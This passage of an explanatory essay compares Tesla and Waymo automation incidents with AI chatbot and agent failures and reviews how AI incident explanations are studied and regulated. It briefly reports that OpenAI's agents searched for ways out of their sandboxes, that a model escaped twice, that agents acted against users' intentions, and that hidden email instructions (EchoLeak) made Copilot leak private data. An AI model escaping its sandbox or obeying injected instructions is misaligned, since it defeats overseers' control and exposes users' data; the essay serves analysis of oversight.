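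In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing its path near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five gave responses the NTSB considered acceptable, but by January 2020 Tesla had not formally replied. Tesla told investigators of a later crash that operating domain limits did not apply to Autopilot "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

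A similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a road with 34 junctions and driveways in five miles. The driver switched on the automated steering about ten seconds before impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At 69 miles an hour, Tesla's first warning would have come only after about 25 seconds, in which the car would have travelled nearly half a mile.

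The NTSB accepted much of Tesla's position, attributing the crash mainly to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. But it also concluded that the car driver was inattentive probably because he relied too much on Autopilot. The NTSB had repeatedly found that people are bad at supervising automation. It named two contributing causes, Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such restrictions.

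Hundreds of drivers failing in the same way is much stronger evidence against a car than one inattentive driver. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use and excluded about half, for reasons such as poor data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something in front of it that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal.

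The timing supports this reading. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this, and for at least ten seconds in 19. The drivers had still met Tesla's own requirements for showing that they were paying attention.

Kelley's method would also require a comparison with other cars. NHTSA found that Tesla was an outlier because it combined weak checks on attention with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it. For instance, if a driver adjusted the steering, Autopilot's steering switched off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. In the other systems NHTSA tested, the automated steering paused and then resumed.

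NHTSA concluded that the design had led to "foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse that a manufacturer can expect and should design against. A driver who looks away is still careless, but if the manufacturer can predict that many drivers will do so, the product has to be safe even when they do.

In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled more than two million cars and acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. As NHTSA describes it, the remedy addressed drivers' attention by improving warnings and making it clearer which features were active, but it did not restrict Autopilot to the roads specified in its manual. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy worked, partly because cars had crashed after receiving it.

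The same dispute reached a jury in the Benavides case. In April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee drove an Autopilot-equipped Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while reaching for a dropped phone. He killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. Tesla blamed McGee. That defense had worked in an earlier trial over a fatal crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, but the driver in that case had been drinking and was on the side suing Tesla, whereas Benavides was a bystander.

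In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The judgment still required Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Marquette University Law School, 2025). The jury thus held the driver mainly responsible but also judged that Tesla's conduct deserved punishment.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case is now before a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs argue that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A decision for Tesla would change who pays,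 but it would not explain why so many other drivers failed to react.

### What miles can measure

Tesla's figures also show how a crash rate can mislead even when everyone agrees on the unit. Tesla's cars usually report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or a similar device. NHTSA calculated that airbags go off in only 18% of police-reported crashes. If someone compared Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes by other cars, Teslas would look more than five times as safe even if they were no safer.

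Tesla avoids this error when it compares its cars with and without Autopilot, because it counts airbag crashes for both. But if people mostly use Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer junctions and pedestrians, Autopilot will look safer than it is. The NTSB listed exposure data for automated vehicles among the safety issues it examined after the Williston crash.

The number of crashes doesn't show how safe a fleet is without the number of miles driven. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, tripled in Los Angeles in a year as it put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per mile was falling. For example, a fleet that drove two million miles at five crashes per million miles would have ten crashes. If it drove eight million miles the next year at 3.75 crashes per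 million, it would have 30 crashes, even though its crash rate had fallen by 25%.

Waymo has the most extensive driverless record of the three companies. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious crashes. These large differences are good evidence about injuries on the roads where Waymo mostly drove, but weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer. An average over all roads also reveals little about situations that make up a small share of the miles driven.

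### Waymo: on to the freeway

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, starting with selected riders. One early passenger in Los Angeles said the car mostly kept right and never exceeded 65 miles an hour, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that the DMV approved a much larger operating area in California the same month.

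Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". An engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, noted that construction and police activity could also differ there, and Waymo's cars later had trouble with both.

| Date | What happened | Driverless freeway rides |
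|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeways to some riders | Allowed in three areas |
| May 2026 | Cars drive into closed construction lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo pauses them everywhere |
| June 2026 | Waymo recalls nearly 3,900 cars | Paused |
| July 2026 | Waymo updates the software | Waymo restarts them |
| 5 November 2026 | Three cars enter a construction closure near Burlingame | Allowed |
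| 6 November 2026 | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic | Allowed |
| 11 November 2026 | The DMV finds an "imminent hazard" | Barred in California, and Waymo then pauses them elsewhere |

These dates come mainly from Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) and The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

In June, Waymo blamed its own software in a recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The company said its cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, or enter one because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo had also taken its cars off freeways before the DMV required it. It therefore acknowledged an internal cause and reconsidered its operating domain, a response missing from the Cruise and Tesla cases.

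The repair was still inadequate. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV noted the November incidents had happened despite the corrective actions. A company can find the right cause and still overestimate how well it has fixed it, as OpenAI also did in July 2026 when it repaired Artifactory and restarted its tests.

In November, Waymo emphasised that the construction incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. According to Potter, Waymo also called them "largely isolated incidents". The DMV treated them as a pattern because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working.

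The DMV's reading is more convincing. If cars enter active construction zones 20 times a year, with a 2% chance of hitting a worker each time, there is still about a 67% chance that they will hit nobody that year. The 82% figure cannot show which reading is right, because a car that enters a construction zone and hits nobody adds nothing to the count of injuries.

Calling an event an edge case can have the same effect as blaming chance. In autumn 2025, Mawakana used the phrase about a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped school bus. By December, Waymo had recalled about 3,000 vehicles after several such incidents. Large fleets regularly encounter rare situations. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so one that happens once in 100,000 rides will happen about five times a week.

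California's DMV set no end date when it announced the restriction. Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. Waymo may continue to operate on ordinary streets, where the DMV has not found the same danger. The DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless service altogether.

### What carries over to chatbots and agents

Tesla's manual resembles the terms of use that OpenAI cited in the Raine case. Both companies set a limit in writing, let people use the product beyond it, and pointed to the limit after someone died. The NTSB observed that cars like Tesla's can identify the type of road they are on. Similarly, ChatGPT repeatedly detected that Adam Raine was in danger.

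To stay within a safe domain, a chatbot may need to change how it responds instead of refusing to operate. If Autopilot refuses to switch on, the driver can still drive, but a chatbot that ends the conversation when someone mentions suicide might leave that person with nobody to talk to.

AI agents have a closer equivalent to a list of permitted roads, because a developer can specify which files, networks and accounts an agent may use, and other software can enforce those limits. Amazon's Kiro had broader permissions than Amazon expected, which is like a car driving outside its domain because nobody had set the boundary correctly. But unlike a Waymo car, which does not look for a way onto a barred road, OpenAI's agents searched for ways out of their sandboxes, so an agent's limits have to work even when the agent tries to get around them.

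It is much harder to list the conditions in which a general chatbot is safe, because people can ask it about anything, and the same question may be harmless from a nurse and dangerous from someone in distress. Microsoft's five-turn limit on Bing was a simple operating domain based only on conversation length. A developer could set similar limits for particular uses, but no list would cover every use.

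Chatbots also lack an agreed unit of exposure. Suppose a chatbot causes ten incidents in a million conversations that average ten messages each. A year later, it causes 15 in a million conversations that average 20 messages. The rate per conversation has risen by 50%, but the rate per message has fallen by 25%, and a company could truthfully publish whichever looked better. Exposure is even harder to measure for agents, because one task may take a minute and another several days. The rule of three works with any of these units but provides no basis for choosing between them.

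Human drivers also provide a rough standard for comparison, since police and insurers have recorded crashes for decades. Nobody has similar records of how often a friend, a doctor or a search engine fails someone who asks for the kind of help people seek from chatbots. And a car crash usually leaves visible damage, while a chatbot's contribution to someone's decline may leave only a private transcript.

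In all three car cases, outsiders obtained evidence that the company had not volunteered or had interpreted differently. NHTSA could demand crash reports, the DMV could withhold a permit, and a court could let the Benavides family put their case to a jury. Few bodies can compel AI developers to hand over incident records, although courts and state attorneys general sometimes can. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents had to accept the company's limits on what they examined. Some people have proposed permanent investigators for AI incidents, and the NTSB would be a natural model. It investigates causes without assigning blame, and the law bars plaintiffs from using its reports in suits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear what it finds. But it can only recommend changes. Tesla's Autopilot recall came more than six years after the NTSB's advice to the company and followed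 an investigation by NHTSA, which has regulatory power over defects.

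## How are these patterns studied at AI companies?

No agency routinely investigates AI incidents as the NTSB investigates crashes, so researchers who study how AI companies explain their failures rely mainly on news reports and company statements. These sources record what a company said in public. To learn whether an explanation led the company to keep a threshold too high, researchers also need to know what level it thought was safe before the incident, and companies seldom publish that.

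### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly news articles, about harm or near harm involving AI. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. They recorded whether the press had identified the developer and the deployer (the organisation that put the system to use), and whether the two were the same. Two of the researchers also sorted the victims into groups, such as users, employees and the general public, and checked each other's labels.

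Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged some reports as "responses", a label meant for official public statements from whoever built or deployed the system. Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. The rest contained reactions from victims, campaigners or legislators, or a company's answers to a journalist or regulator.

Those answers often blamed a third party or the user. After critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said that an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it. Both statements may be true. Richards and colleagues did not count how many answers blamed outsiders or check whether the blame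 was fair, so their study shows that such answers occur but not how often companies use them to avoid responsibility.

They also found that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, mostly involving deepfakes, but in 29% of those with a tagged response. However, 97% of the tagged reports were not official responses, so these figures mainly reflect how strongly other people reacted and are weak evidence about which companies are candid.

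The reliance on press coverage is a larger problem. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, nearly all the reports are in English, and a few people submit a large share of them. Suppose users cause 90 of a company's incidents and its own software causes 10. If journalists report nine of the 10 software faults but only nine of the 90 user errors, the database will contain nine of each. A researcher would then wrongly reject the company's claim that users cause most of its incidents.

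### Coding what companies say

Researchers can study explanations more directly by labelling companies' statements according to written rules, a method called coding. A coder would collect a company's first statement about each incident, list every cause the company gives and label each one as internal or external. A second coder would label the same statements without seeing the first coder's labels.

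The coding rules matter because many statements are ambiguous. One coder might label Amazon's "user error" explanation for the Kiro outage external because it doesn't blame the product, while another might label it internal because the user was an Amazon engineer.

Agreement between coders can also look better than it is. Suppose two coders label 100 statements, and each labels 80 of them external. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on about 68. Agreeing on 84 is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a score of 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, the usual measure. Many researchers would want clearer coding rules before relying on labels with that score.

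Coders can then compare a company's first explanation of an incident with its later ones, since xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all changed their explanations of incidents. Coders who used only the labels "internal" and "external" could miss the change at OpenAI, because a software flaw in its sandbox and a fault in its model are both internal. It would help to record what each explanation implies the company should change, such as its model, its test environment, its users' access or nothing.

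The direction in which companies correct their first accounts of incidents is useful evidence of whether they favour themselves. If first accounts are wrong only because companies write them in a hurry, some companies should blame themselves at first and later find an outside cause. If companies favour themselves, most corrections should shift blame towards the company. The accounts from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all moved towards the developer's own model or decisions, but all three would do so one time in eight even if both directions were equally likely. These cases are also well known partly because the explanations changed.

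Closer investigation can also clear a model. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers who investigated worrying model behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Coders should therefore not assume that a revised account is more accurate because it is less favourable to the company or its model.

In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, Maeda and Buening (2026) argue that the language of "AI safety" presents harms from human-like AI as malfunctions or user errors, even though the causes are structural. Researchers could classify companies' statements to measure how often they fit that description, but this would not show what the companies' staff believe.

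### Frameworks for finding causes

A causal framework gives investigators a list of possible causes to check, so that they do not stop at the first plausible one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework with three categories. System factors are features the agent carries into every task, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion and include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The paper uses the word "cognitive" without assuming that agents think as people do.

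In their account, system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the incident. In the earlier example, the father types his child's weight in pounds without stating the unit. The missing unit is a contextual factor, and the model makes an error of understanding when it treats the number as kilograms. A possible system factor is that the developer trained the model mainly on pharmacists' questions, which always state the unit. An investigator who stopped at the missing unit would blame the father and might never look at the training data.

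Each possible cause requires different evidence. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private information, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public account does not establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These faults might need different repairs. An investigator would need Copilot's activity logs and written reasoning to tell them apart.

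Companies may delete such evidence before anyone asks for it. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic normally kept users' conversations for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules, and some approved customers could arrange for no storage. A harm that develops over months, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, could be hard to reconstruct from 30 days of records.

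The framework also includes little about managers. Ezell and colleagues draw on an aviation scheme that has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation's influence. Their own three categories cover how a developer designs an agent, but none is specifically for a decision to release it to 100 million people, so an investigator could fill in all three without asking whether the deployment level was too high.

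The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal of July 2026. Under the proposal, investigators should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes. They would need to interview staff, search the training data and run the models themselves, which would also allow resampling. In the most thorough investigations, developers would remove parts of the training data and check whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so companies will usually have to decide what to do next before it ends.

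### What the public blames

Researchers can also study how other people assign blame. In the *PNAS* opinion article *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that when people blame an AI system, the blame contains information about what went wrong. They object to the common view that such blame is mere scapegoating, though they agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible and that blaming it can protect the people who designed and deployed it.

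Killoran and Park divide complaints about AI systems into three kinds. People who say they do not understand how a system reached its decision may be pointing to poor transparency. Those who say they could not overrule it may be pointing to a loss of human control. Those who condemn the outcome as unethical or dangerous may be pointing to a breach of widely shared standards. Killoran and Park suggest that companies investigate these complaints instead of treating them as a public relations problem.

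The categories the article proposes could help a researcher spot causes that a company's account leaves out. For example, if users keep complaining that they could not stop an agent, an explanation that mentions only user error looks incomplete. But the article does not test whether the categories identify the true cause, and people who know little about how a system works may blame the wrong part of it.

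A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret. The article opens with a lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth, an American insurer, used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care to elderly patients and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth says the algorithm was only a guide and people made the decisions. If so few patients do appeal, a small number of complaints is little evidence that the decisions were sound.

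### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team, and that METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

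Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo published for its six-person, four-month assessment. The evaluators' rights to publish differ considerably:

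| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out of a report | What the evaluator can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories | Publicly question the redactions without revealing what they cover |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The whole report, because publication needs approval | Anthropic may expand its rights after the first review |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions | Explain how the redactions affect its conclusions |

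OpenAI cannot demand a redaction from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

These limits matter for studying explanations because the earliest explanations are likely to be in staff conversations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

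ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assessors' assignments on models' alignment, their internal workings and the company's monitoring. These could produce good evidence about whether OpenAI's safeguards work, but none is a study of how its managers explained past incidents or set limits afterwards. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported in the same article, might reveal more about this if it forces the company to hand over internal records. The state's attorney general says the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

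Even a candid evaluator has reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation, but they accepted about $400,000 in free use of its models. They wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. METR (2026) warned readers not to treat its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information, though it had not changed any.

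### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. They must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved their internal use of a model. They can meet these requirements without naming a cause. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, since its loss-of-control category covers only cases that cause death or injury.

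SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and publish a justification when they make a major change. An incident alone does not require them to reconsider a threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also required reports to include only the date, the reasons the event qualified and a short description.

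The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and a code of practice explains how signatories can comply. Ezell and colleagues note that the code's third draft required incident reports to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, though the EU had not explained how to conduct one. The final code, published in July 2025, kept both requirements. Under the code, companies may also need to reassess their safety frameworks if serious incidents or near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

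A company could reassess its framework without changing any threshold. Researchers may not learn what the company reported, because European reports go to regulators and California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state plans to publish only anonymous summaries.

### Why existing records cannot settle the question

Researchers have few incidents to study, and most come from a handful of companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The collection is useful, but cases from the same company are not independent, since the same managers and lawyers may have shaped all of its explanations of the incidents.

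Companies also choose much of what they disclose. Suppose a company has 100 incidents and lowers its threshold after 20 of them. If it publishes those 20 and a quarter of the others, outsiders will see 40 incidents and conclude that it lowers its threshold half the time. A company with the same record that published every incident would look worse.

Hindsight also distorts judgement. Once people know that a model escaped twice, the first explanation can look like an excuse, even if it was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Researchers can reduce this bias by showing the people classifying explanations only the first statement, with the company's name and all later findings removed.

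Safety frameworks describe dangerous abilities but seldom state how many people can use a model before the company expects serious harm. If nobody wrote that estimate down, no coding method can recover it. When a company keeps its limits after an incident, researchers without the estimate cannot tell whether it ignored the evidence or had expected about that much harm from the start.

### A study that could test the hypothesis

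A better study would begin before a model's release. Each company would write down the highest deployment level it considers safe and how many incidents of each kind it expects, then give the sealed record to an outside body. The theory of misguided learning shows that a developer with the wrong threshold can still predict incidents accurately at one deployment level, so the forecasts should cover at least two.

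The staff who investigated an incident would submit their first explanation within a fixed time, such as ten days, before the press office edits it. Two coders who do not know the company, its threshold or any later findings would label the causes it gives. Separate investigators would then examine the logs and use resampling where possible to determine whether the threshold was too high. Six months later, researchers would compare the new threshold with the original, check whether the company had changed the deployment level, and count repeat incidents relative to the amount of use.

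The independent investigation is essential because a company that correctly blames an attacker may have no reason to lower its threshold. The hypothesis makes its main prediction about companies whose thresholds were too high:

| First explanation | If investigators find the threshold was sound | If investigators find it was too high |
|---|---|---|
| External | Keeping the threshold is reasonable | The hypothesis predicts few reductions and more repeat incidents |
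| Internal | Lowering the threshold may be unnecessary | The hypothesis predicts more reductions and fewer repeat incidents |

Suppose investigators find 60 incidents in which the threshold was too high, and that companies first blamed themselves for 30 and outsiders for the other 30. If the companies lowered the threshold after 15 of the first group but only 6 of the second, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. With ten incidents in each group, the same proportions would give 5 and 2, which could easily be chance. The study would therefore need many companies or several years of data, and even more incidents if those within a company resemble each other. Including near misses would increase the number of cases.

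Differences in severity could also distort the results. After a serious incident, a company may both blame itself and lower its threshold because regulators are watching. The researchers could compare incidents of similar severity, but random selection would be more convincing. Companies could send a randomly chosen half of their minor incidents to outside investigators before deciding whether to change the threshold, and handle the other half as usual. If mistaken explanations keep thresholds too high, then in cases where the threshold was too high, outside investigations should lead to more reductions than the usual process.

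The hypothesis would be seriously weakened if companies that wrongly blamed outsiders lowered their thresholds as often as those that blamed themselves, and had no more repeat incidents. It would also be weakened if investigators confirmed nearly all the external explanations and found few thresholds that were too high. If companies kept excessive thresholds whatever they blamed, even after outside investigators corrected their explanations, commercial pressure would be a more likely reason than a mistaken explanation.

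Companies may be reluctant to take part, because a sealed forecast of harm could become evidence in a lawsuit. Legislators could make the forecasts inadmissible in lawsuits, as they have done with NTSB reports, though victims might then lose useful evidence. The companies that volunteered would probably be the most willing to admit mistakes, so even a reassuring result might not apply to the rest.
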